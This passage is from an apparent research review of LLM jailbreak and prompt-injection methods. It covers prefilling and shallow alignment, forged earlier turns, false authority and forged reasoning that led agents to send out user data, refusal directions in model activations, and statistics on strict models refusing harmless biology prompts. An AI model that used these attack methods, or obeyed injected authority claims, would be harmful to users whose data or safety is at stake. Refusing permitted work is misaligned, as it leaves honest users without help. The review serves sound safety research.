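The opposing view is that professional framing works because honest professionals and students ask similar things. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) includes a survey about seven requests that could come from either a malicious or a normal user. Respondents were told that answering might help the former and that refusing might turn away the latter. They disagreed about all seven, and 49.5% wanted the model to answer a question about manipulation in relationships, which a victim might well ask. A survey can't establish the right policy, but a developer who trains on human judgments will get inconsistent labels for such requests, and the model's inconsistency would then reflect disagreement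 among people.

Strict models turn away honest users. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that models should refuse for the general public and 144 that they should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was nearly the same, at 95.5% and 78.7%. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, but many of those refused few of the dangerous ones. The harmless prompts that the strict models refused were concentrated in topics close to the dangerous ones, where a teacher or researcher would most need an answer.

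This trade-off is not completely fixed. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the rate at which it answered harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points. But the change seems to have come from a filter around the model, which went from making none of the refusals to making almost all of them, so it doesn't show that refusal training can achieve the same. Weidener and colleagues also found that Grok 4.20, the model with the largest gap between its refusals of dual-use and harmless tasks, ranked only seventh of 19 by overall refusal rate. They caution that judging whether a model was right to refuse a borderline task would take expert review, and an automatic score can't settle this if the labels it relies on are in doubt.

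What the user asks for may matter more than who the user claims to be. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The model answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. Current models evidently allow extensive discussion of sensitive subjects, as their developers probably intended. Coursework and exam questions look like requests for explanation, but an attacker can use them to ask for every practical detail. If that is why these questions work, the models' weakness is less that they trust professors than that they fail to notice when a request for teaching has become a request for instructions.

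I think the two views are mostly about different requests. When a policy forbids giving the information to anyone, a model that gives it to an attacker posing as an academic shows a failure of safety training, even if some real chemists would ask for honest reasons. The requests that Burzyński and colleagues used are largely of this kind, and their judge gave full marks only to detailed, practical answers. For dual-use questions, a model with a good refusal policy may well have to answer some people who ideally would be refused, because the text of a message doesn't establish who sent it.

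Marshall and colleagues propose handling this with tiered access. Models would refuse to give general users the most dangerous material, give verified researchers access to dual-use material, and answer harmless questions for everyone. Verified users would not need to state their profession in a prompt, so models could ignore such claims without penalizing real professionals. Tiered access would help less with expert personas, because asking the target model to act as a tutor involves no claim about the asker to verify. The model would still have to recognize that the tutor's lesson contains information it should withhold.

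## Continuation priming and dictated answers

In continuation priming, an attacker writes the prompt so that the harmful answer would naturally come next. In the simplest form, the attacker asks the target to repeat a passage. In another, the attacker supplies a heading, summary or table that such an answer would normally follow. The attacker can also dictate the opening words of the answer, or demand a format with no room for a refusal, such as a bare list. A strict format often determines the opening too, because having to start with a list item rules out starting with an apology.

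These tactics work through the prompt, so the target can still refuse. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can instead write the start of the answer directly, which is called prefilling. Most of the measurements below use prefilling because it gives researchers exact control over how the answer starts. An attacker who can only send messages will usually have less success.

### Why repetition comes first

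When Li and colleagues rewarded their attacker with log p_target(*y* | *x*), it found repetition before any other tactic. The reward is a sum over the tokens of the answer:

log p_target(*y* | *x*) = Σ log p_target(*y*ₖ | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎), summed over *k*,

where *y*ₖ is the *k*th token and *y*₍<ₖ₎ is everything before it. Suppose the wanted answer has 20 tokens. A good lead-in might make each of them 80% likely, which gives the whole answer a probability of 1.2% and a reward of −4.46. If the prompt contains the answer and asks for it back, each token might be 99% likely. The probability is then 82% and the reward −0.20. A lead-in can fix the subject of an answer, but many wordings would still fit, and the reward is for one exact wording.

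Repetition is also easy to learn, since the same instruction works for every answer, while a lead-in has to suit the particular text.

An attacker who already has the harmful text gains nothing by having the target repeat it. Dictating only the first line is more useful because the target writes the rest. But an attacker rewarded for getting the target to produce a fixed opening would favor this tactic even if the target's safety training were not especially weak against it. Studying the target without a trained attacker gives better evidence of such a weakness.

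### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained chat models with the base models they came from. They took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. At every position *k* of these answers, they measured how differently the two models would continue:

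D_KL(π_aligned(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) ‖ π_base(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎)) = Σ π_aligned(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) × log [π_aligned(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) / π_base(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎)],

summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary. A value of zero means that safety training has not changed the prediction at that position. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

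The opening of an answer also strongly affects base models. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training could get most of its effect by making the model start one. Llama 2's chat model began with one of two stock refusal phrases in 96.1% of cases.

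A small example shows what follows. Let *s* be the probability that the answer opens with a refusal, and let *r* be the probability that the model returns to refusing after a compliant opening. If an answer that opens with a refusal stays one, then

P(refusal) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*.

Two imaginary models could both open with a refusal 98% of the time, even though the shallow one has an *r* of 5% and the deep one an *r* of 95%.

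| Test | Shallow model | Deep model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses on a single try | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| Refuses on all of 20 tries | 68% | 98% |
| Refuses after the attacker supplies a compliant opening | 5% | 95% |

A developer who asks each harmful question once would see almost no difference between these models. Supplying the opening removes *s* from the calculation, leaving only *r*.

Llama 2, the real chat model, behaved much more like the shallow one. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, up from nearly zero without them.

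Fine-tuning experiments support the same account. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful examples, and six small updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The updates changed its predictions for the first tokens most. When the researchers used a training objective that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens, the rate after full fine-tuning was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning.

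### Why training stops there, and a remedy

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to a lack of training examples in which a response starts giving harmful instructions and then refuses. People who write demonstrations don't write such responses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so it gets almost no practice in abandoning one.

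Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, that the training signal shrinks once a refusal has begun. In ordinary fine-tuning, the signal on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02, then 1 − p is 0.98. It might give the next token a probability of 0.9, which reduces 1 − p to 0.1. Their theorem assumes that later tokens become almost certain, but the probabilities they measured leveled off at around 0.5. The argument therefore explains why training changes the later tokens less, but not why it would leave them almost untouched.

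Qi and colleagues tested a remedy, recovery training, that supplies the missing examples. Each contains a harmful request, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. *k* is zero half the time and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
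|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG, a search for a string to append to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

A few hundred examples stopped most of the prefilling attacks, as we would expect if the cause was a gap in the safety data. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The examples were much less effective against GCG, even though GCG searches for strings that make the model open with agreement. The string remains in the prompt after the first token, so it may also affect the rest of the answer.

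Lyu and colleagues found another limit by letting Llama 2 begin a normal refusal, inserting a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point, and having the model continue. If refusal failed only at the start of an answer, the insertion should rarely work. The table compares prefilling with insertion after three kinds of additional safety training, using harmful text of 25 or 100 tokens.

| Additional training | Prefilling, 25 | Prefilling, 100 | Insertion, 25 | Insertion, 100 |
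|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from an insertion | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The model evidently tends to continue whatever text came last, even after a long refusal. The first tokens matter mainly because that is where an ordinary answer either refuses or complies. Training on insertions protected against prefilling nearly as well as training on harmful openings did, so it may be better to train models to recover at many points in the answer.

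### Newer models and reasoning models

The 2024 measurements used small models that are now old, but the weakness has persisted. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 kinds of supplied opening on 50 open-weight model set-ups, using 179 clearly harmful requests. They wrote five versions of each kind and counted a request as a success if any of the 115 openings worked. The success rate was close to 100% for nearly all the models and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the large recent ones. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

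So many tries would raise the success rate of almost any attack. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests when the researchers asked 115 times with no supplied opening. But the best single kind of opening succeeded within five tries on 74% to over 90% of requests for most of the large models. Many developers therefore seem to share this gap in their safety data, which would explain why such a specific weakness is so widespread.

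Recovery training may also work only on harmful openings about as long as those in its examples. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer openings. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text. A version of Gemma 2 with recovery training refused 58% of the requests in one benchmark after 500 tokens, compared with 0.4% for the ordinary version. These figures include only refusals that used familiar phrases within the next 50 tokens, so they may miss some. Just 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data also cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate from 90% to 10% at a depth of 100 tokens.

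The same group restored refusals without retraining the model. In a chat model's input, a special marker shows where an answer begins. When the researchers inserted this marker again partway through a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose to over 95%, even 500 tokens into the answer. So the model could still refuse, but its refusals depended heavily on being at the start of an answer.

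Other training methods can change where the divergence appears. Two 2026 papers measured it again token by token. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* found that training in stages suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training, including at token positions 20 to 100, and made models more robust to prefilling. In *ShallowDefend*, the model writes an assessment before it decides whether to answer. The difference between the versions with and without safety training spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision.

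Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether reasoning helps four open-weight models avoid the problem by letting them reconsider a request before answering. They cut each chain of reasoning short after 20% of its length and sampled eight answers from that point. The answers agreed about as often as they would if each had a 95% chance of reaching the same outcome. Turning reasoning off changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model gave both fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals with reasoning on.

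This early commitment differs somewhat from shallow alignment in chat models. The first word of the reasoning predicted the outcome little better than chance, but a classifier using the model's internal state at that word scored 0.84 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance). The outcome was apparently settled while the model processed the prompt, so changing one word might not be enough to reverse it.

A model can give less safe answers when it continues reasoning begun by a less safe model. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe model in a family and had other models continue from there. The share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1% for the largest model in the family, and from 95.2% to 76.7% for a model from another family.

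They then adapted recovery training to reasoning. During reinforcement learning, some harmful requests came with the start of an unsafe chain of reasoning, and some harmless ones came with the start of an overcautious one. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the models had to abandon the bad start to earn it. This training raised safety scores on direct harmful requests by an average of 12.3% compared with the same reinforcement learning without bad starts. It also made the models more helpful on harmless requests that they tended to refuse.

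### Priming through earlier turns

An attacker can also put the harmful text in an earlier turn, without dictating how the new answer begins. *Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with invented conversations. An uncensored helper model rewrites the harmful request as, for example, academic research, fiction or a historical case. It then writes a mildly harmful reply, which the attacker presents to the target as the target's own earlier answer. In a final message, the attacker asks for alternatives if the invented reply is complete, or for the missing details if it is only an outline.

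Miao and colleagues tried this on eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful behaviors. With up to three conversations per request, complete replies succeeded on an average of 94.8% of requests and outlines on 89.1%. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the highest of five harm scores. The target's answers were mostly new wording rather than copies of the invented reply.

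To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time, allowing one conversation per request.

| What the target receives | Average success |
|---|---|
| Rewritten request, complete reply, follow-up | 78.8% |
| Rewritten request, outline, follow-up | 73.3% |
| Original request, complete reply, follow-up | 57.2% |
| Rewritten request alone | 48.5% |
| Rewritten request, a bare statement of agreement, follow-up | 40.5% |
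| Original request, outline, follow-up | 29.9% |

The bare agreement did no better than the rewritten request alone. If the attack worked simply because the target appeared to have agreed already, this version should have done well. The content of the invented reply must matter, perhaps because it sets a level of detail or makes the subject seem acceptable in this conversation. The attack also hardly depended on the conversation format. It still succeeded 74.8% of the time when the researchers put everything into a single message without speaker labels.

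Rewriting the request mattered especially for GPT-4.1. When the attack kept the complete invented reply but used the request's original wording, its success rate on that model fell from 78.5% to 20.0%. Much of the apparent effect of priming here therefore depends on giving the request a respectable purpose. The complete replies are also less worrying than the outlines, because an attacker who can supply a complete reply already has a harmful answer and is asking for another.

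### Attacks that leave the opening free

The shallow-alignment account correctly predicts that supplied openings work and that training on recovery blocks many of them. But an agreeable opening doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Nurlanov and colleagues used random search to find 20-token strings that attack Llama 2, and single-try success rose from 42% to 78% when they chose strings by the model's full answers as well as its opening.

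The account also explains little about academic framing. The tutor and exam-question prompts that Burzyński and colleagues' attackers used on Gemma supplied no part of the answer, so they must lower *s*, the probability that the answer opens with a refusal. Under shallow alignment, much of the refusal happens at the opening, but this doesn't explain why a tutor's request makes a refusal less likely.

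Recovery training didn't make Gemma 2 more resistant to AutoDAN, an attack that evolves fluent prompts from jailbreaks written by people. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that AutoDAN succeeded on 94% of requests to their recovery-trained model, compared with 92% for the ordinary model. By the formula above, a refusal rate of 6% means that *r*, the chance that the model notices harmful content partway through and stops, can't have been higher than 6%. Yet the same model recovered from a 500-token harmful opening on 58% of direct requests, so the jailbreak prompts must have made recovery less likely as well as changing the opening. However, the researchers counted any answer without a refusal as a success, and some of those answers may have contained nothing harmful to refuse.

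Reasoning models gave more encouraging results. Peng and colleagues' training raised safety scores by an average of 21.0% on jailbreak prompts, including role-play, even though nobody supplied any of the reasoning during the test. Perhaps a model that practices questioning its own reasoning learns to reassess the request, while the older recovery training mostly teaches a model to stop when it sees harmful text. However, the two studies used different models and attacks, and Peng and colleagues' starting models had limited safety training.

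A more direct test would take a model trained to recover from harmful openings, supply the same opening after a plain request and after a coursework version of it, and compare how often the model returns to refusing. If it does so much less often after the coursework version, academic framing weakens refusal throughout the answer, and training the model to recover only after plain requests will not be enough.

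## False premises and false authority

An attacker can also mislead the target with false statements. A language model accepts most statements in its prompt without evidence, much as people do in conversation, so a false one can lead it to a wrong answer or a prohibited action. The statement may be about the world, or about who is speaking and what they have authorized.

### Questions with a mistake built in

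Li and colleagues trained attackers to make Llama-3.1 8B support common misconceptions, such as the belief that matadors wave red capes because red angers bulls. They took these from the wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong. The attacker first wrote an answer supporting the misconception, then a prompt likely to produce that answer. With the best of 25 prompts, the attackers from all rounds combined succeeded on 85.2% of the misconceptions.

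In the bullfighting example, the attacker asked which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke the bull, and the target answered that the cape's movement and color stimulate the bull's instinct to attack. Bulls react to the movement, not the color. The target introduced this error itself, since the question didn't mention color and its only premise, that matadors provoke bulls with something visible, is true. Other prompts do contain a falsehood, such as the one that treated a vampire bite as real. The 85.2% therefore includes both prompts with false premises and prompts that only steer the target toward a subject it gets wrong.

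Reinforcement learning hardly improved this attack. The attacker trained only by imitation already succeeded on 81.7% of the misconceptions, compared with 42% of the harmful requests. Refusal training gave the target some protection from harmful requests, but it apparently had no comparable protection from misleading questions. Llama-3.1 8B also served as the judge, so it may have read its own misconceptions into vague answers.

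A small model may not have learned that bulls ignore red. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When helpfulness backfires* by using facts that the models had learned. For example, they asked the models to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand name for the same drug. The models had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier tests, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied for all 50 pairs of names, and Llama 3 70B, the most resistant of the five models, refused only 21. When the researchers allowed refusal in the prompt and reminded the models to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests and gave the right reason.

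The false claim in such a request is a presupposition, something the sentence treats as already settled. Sieker and Lachenmaier (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, point out that this makes presuppositions an effective way to introduce false information unnoticed. The three models they tested, including GPT-4o, struggled to reject false presuppositions about politics. Even a model that notices a false claim may later accept it. In a conversation printed in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), a model corrects a user who assumes that swimming right after a meal causes dangerous cramps. The model maintains the correction through three rounds of objections, then endorses the false claim.

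Models also check a premise less often when they can use it. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four small models math problems, each followed by a question that the problem didn't give enough information to answer. Each question came with an invented premise, which was either useless, such as a character's birthplace, or usable, such as a price. When the premise was useless, 67% to 92% of responses pointed out that the question had no answer, depending on the model, compared with 47% to 84% when it was usable.

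Madiraju acknowledges that this behavior can be reasonable, because a user who supplies a price probably wants the model to calculate with it. The model's failure in another test is harder to justify. Madiraju changed one number partway through a worked solution so that it contradicted the problem, and the one model tested detected the error only 34% of the time. When the wrong number came late in the solution, the model reached the correct answer 34.5% of the time, compared with 97.9% when the number was missing.

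### Claims about permission

The false statement in a prompt injection is usually about what the agent is permitted to do. The agent can reason from the statement because it provides a rule to apply. Attackers invent policies, describe procedures that require the malicious action, forge earlier turns in which the user agreed to it, or pose as an administrator.

In the vending-machine attack described by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator. It had a description of the agent and a simulation to practice on. Besides the price cut, it achieved its two other goals by getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

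OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a real email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and stated that the user's assistant was fully authorized to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. OpenAI compares such attacks to social engineering, in which a criminal deceives an employee instead of breaking into a computer.

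A model may accept a false identity without granting the permission that goes with it. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), a user claimed to be the model's developer, and the model replied that it couldn't check this. The user then asked it to devise a test to verify developers and answered the questions. Both models tested declared the user verified, although the only new evidence came from the conversation. The experiment did not show that they then gave the user any additional access.

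In a second GPT-Red case, the target mistook the attacker's text for its own reasoning. The attacker planted a search result with some realistic content, followed by text in the style of the target's private reasoning. This text cited an invented policy, explained how it applied, and concluded that the target should run a certain command. The target referred to the passage as its own earlier reasoning and ran the command, which sent simulated user data to the attacker.

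Such forged reasoning appeared later in GPT-Red's training than simple override commands, which make the conflict with the developer obvious. A forged policy hides that conflict because the agent appears to be following the rules.

### Judging the speaker by style

Whether an agent should believe a claim about permission depends on who makes it. As with claims about a profession, the agent can use Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of approval by P(claim | approved) / P(claim | not approved).

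Suppose there is a 1% chance that the user approved an action. Users rarely confirm actions they haven't approved, so a confirmation from the user might be 1,000 times as likely if they had approved the action as if they hadn't. That would raise the chance to 91%. If the same claim is on a web page that an attacker can edit, the chance should stay at about 1%, because the attacker would write it whether or not the user had approved the action. An agent that mistakes the page for the user would wrongly raise the chance to 91%.

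Chat models receive role tags, which mark whether a passage comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer the speaker mainly from cues other than these tags, especially style. They found the forged-reasoning attack independently of OpenAI and tested it on harmful requests as well as injections, so their results are also relevant to refusal training.

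For each of 313 harmful requests, a language model wrote fake reasoning that imitated the target's style and argued for answering. Each attack added this reasoning to the user's message and was tried once. Direct requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time on the six OpenAI models tested. With the forged reasoning, the success rate was over 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and 17% to 52% on three GPT-5 models. In a separate test, agents summarizing a web page sent a secret file to the attacker in 56% to 70% of attempts.

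The researchers then varied the argument and the style separately.

| Change to the forged reasoning | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd reasons in place of plausible ones | 63% | 60% |
| Same argument without the target's style | 61% | 10% |

The absurd reasons, such as the color of the user's shirt, worked nearly as well as the plausible ones, so the quality of the argument made little difference. But the target usually refused when the same argument no longer sounded like its own reasoning. A false claim that the request was permissible therefore had little effect by itself, but it worked when the target apparently mistook it for a conclusion it had already reached.

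Ye and colleagues also measured how four open models represent the speaker internally. When they put text in the style of a user inside a tool result, the models still represented it mostly as user text. Plainly stating that the text came from the user had a similar effect. In 1,000 injection attempts with the same malicious command, the success rate rose from 2% when the command's representation as user text was weakest to 70% when it was strongest.

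This explains the forged reasoning better than it explains the bullfighting question, which really did come from the user. The target's mistake there was about the subject, not about who was speaking. In both cases, though, the target relied on what was in its context without checking whether the source could reliably establish it.

### Invented treaties

Some false premises work on agents even though a person would dismiss them at once. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft Research had two AI agents negotiate the price of ten coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer valued each at $8, so any price in between benefited both. The researchers had a language model turn about 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 bargaining strategies for the buyer. In some, the buyer cited an invented treaty that capped the price, and in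 others it claimed that the payment system couldn't go any higher.

The sellers handled familiar pressure well, including aggressive demands and ordinary appeals to authority, and sometimes identified the tactic in their reasoning. But some accepted less than $4 when the buyer used one of the odd strategies. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training did not cover such strategies. The people who write attacks and rate answers focus on manipulation that would work on a person, so a model may learn little about claims that no person would believe.

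The effect on strong models was small. GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, compared with 17.1% for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. GPT-5 made no losses in 1,000 rounds against a buyer without special strategies, but its true loss rate could still have been as high as 0.3%. The strategies also included role-play and emotional appeals, and the researchers don't give separate rates for false claims. The result is decent evidence that a small model will sell at a loss to a buyer with a strange story, but weak evidence that frontier models are vulnerable to invented treaties.

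The hypothesis about training coverage also implies that absurd claims work better than plausible ones. Ye and colleagues found them about equally effective, though in a very different setting and with the claims disguised as the target's own reasoning. One test would be to give buyers matched pairs of false claims, one plausible and one absurd, both used to demand the same price.

### The instruction hierarchy

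Developers' main attempt to make models keep track of sources is the instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024. It ranks the parts of a model's input by authority, with system messages first, followed by the developer, the user and tool results. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. Text from a web page or an email ranks lowest, so the agent may use it as information but shouldn't follow instructions in it.

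The ranking helps only if the model can tell which part it is reading. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained to follow the hierarchy, resisted only 5.2% of the forged-reasoning attacks in one set of tests by Wallace and colleagues. GPT-5.6 did far better after training on GPT-Red's attacks. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist injections mostly by memorizing what attacks look like. They argue that, as a result, a model that learns to distrust any text resembling its own reasoning may also come to distrust its actual reasoning.

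A false claim can also get past the hierarchy without containing an instruction. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with a short note that credited a wrong answer to a verified source. In seven of the models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. The models generally accepted the wrong answer more often when the wording was more authoritative. The note doesn't conflict with any instruction, and an agent is supposed to learn facts from its sources, so a rule about whose orders to follow gives little guidance on whether to believe the note.

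The hierarchy also doesn't help much when a user asks an ordinary question with a false premise, because the user is entitled to ask it. The model has to check the premise against the information it has, and often it can't. For this reason, OpenAI compares detecting a well-written injection to detecting a lie, and recommends limiting the damage that a deceived agent can do. For example, if ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate safeguard can block the transfer or ask the user to confirm it.

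### Helpfulness and agreement

Accepting false premises might be a side effect of training models to be helpful and agreeable. The best evidence comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, wrote prompts about 349 claims, with the user appearing more or less convinced of each. Other models then estimated how strongly the user and the tested model each seemed to believe the claim. For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

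log-odds(model's expressed belief) = α + β × log-odds(user's apparent belief),

and the score is 100 times the average β. Suppose a model sounds 50% sure of a claim when the user does. If the user then sounds 90% sure, a model with a score of 70 will sound 82% sure, and a model with a score of 19 will sound 60% sure.

The researchers compared questions asked in conversation to tasks that took the claim for granted, such as writing a report based on a doubtful diagnosis. They kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered.

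| Model, August 2026 | Conversation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

All 18 models scored higher on tasks. The choice of judge changed the task scores by 6 to 34 points, but the difference between the two columns is hard to dismiss. A model that would dispute a claim in conversation may go along with it when the claim is part of an assignment. Attackers usually present their false premises this way, as background to a job.

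The scores alone can't show that training for helpfulness is the cause. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gives more direct evidence because it compares the same models before and after they were trained to be warmer. This training raised the error rate by 11 percentage points when users voiced false beliefs and by 6.8 points on the original questions, so only about four points of the 11-point increase are specific to false beliefs.

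Models' deference to sources seems to be at least partly separate from their agreement with users. Kumar and Chopra identified internal patterns associated with each and suppressed them one at a time. In Qwen3.5, suppressing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 points and with wrong users by 16.8. Suppressing the user pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and with wrong users by 41.6. Two other models showed a similar separation, and a fourth gave no clear result. Training a model to contradict its users may therefore leave it nearly as likely to accept what a document says if the document is marked as verified.

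A little training can make models reject some false premises. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 300 illogical requests about drugs, each paired with a clear rejection. GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate for similar requests about cancer drugs, which were not in the training data, rose from 12% to 100%, and the improvement carried over to questions about singers, writers and places. However, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests, and the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with only 12. Both models may have partly learned to reject requests of a certain form, as models do when they over-refuse.

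Chen and colleagues attribute both sycophancy and jailbreaks to an excess of helpfulness, but they didn't test whether their training also made the models harder to jailbreak. Ye and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would help much. Their target models already refused most harmful requests that came with a false justification in an ordinary style. Refusal training seems to have covered such false premises fairly well, even though models readily accept false premises in harmless tasks. But it had not taught these models to recognize that a justification in the style of their own reasoning came from someone else.

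## What the inside of the target shows

Two tactics can draw out the same harmful answer but affect the target differently. A persona might weaken the target's refusal even though the target still detects the harm, while a disguised request might keep it from detecting the harm at all. In open-weight models, researchers can look for such differences in the activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for every token at every layer. If all tactics disrupted the same part of this computation, they would probably be exploiting the same weakness. A recurring tactic would be better evidence of a specific gap in safety training if each tactic disrupted a different part.

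### The refusal direction

Early results pointed to a single weakness. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations:

**r** = average of **x** over harmful prompts − average of **x** over harmless prompts,

where **x** is the activation at a given layer and token position. They tried many layers and positions and kept the **r** that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects. To remove this refusal direction from an activation, they computed

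**x**′ = **x** − (**r̂** · **x**) **r̂**,

where **r̂** is **r** scaled to length 1. If **x** is (3, 4) and **r̂** is (1, 0), for example, the result is (0, 4). To add the direction, they used **x**′ = **x** + **r**.

In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

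These experiments edit the model's activations, so they don't establish that jailbreak prompts work the same way. Arditi and colleagues tested one such prompt, an optimized string of text that made a small Qwen model comply. The string reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, but a random string of the same length did not. It also shifted the attention of some heads, the components that carry information between tokens, from the harmful request to the string itself. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that copying attention outputs from a successful attack into a failed one, at the position just before the answer, usually made the failed attack work.

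Other jailbreaks have similar effects inside the model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that similarity to the refusal direction drops markedly on jailbreak prompts. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), successful jailbreaks lowered a related harmfulness signal in most models, although the types that lowered it most, such as poems, were not the most successful.

But a shared drop is weak evidence that two tactics work in the same way. Arditi and colleagues chose the direction because it controls refusal, so almost any prompt that stops a model from refusing should lower it. To find out whether the tactics share a mechanism, we need to know what happens earlier in the computation.

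### Several directions

Later work found that refusal depends on more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions **b**₁, …, **b**ₙ for which any mixture

λ₁**b**₁ + … + λₙ**b**ₙ, with no λ below zero,

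also influenced refusal. Such a set of mixtures is called a cone.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because removing one changes what later layers compute. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either left the strength of the other unchanged at every layer, and they still found several independent directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original refusal direction.

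They also optimized a string of text to suppress one of the independent directions, and it jailbroke the model 36% of the time. A prompt can therefore act on that direction, but the string was also optimized to produce a compliant opening, which may account for much of its success. It is unclear whether personas or false premises act on different directions in the cone.

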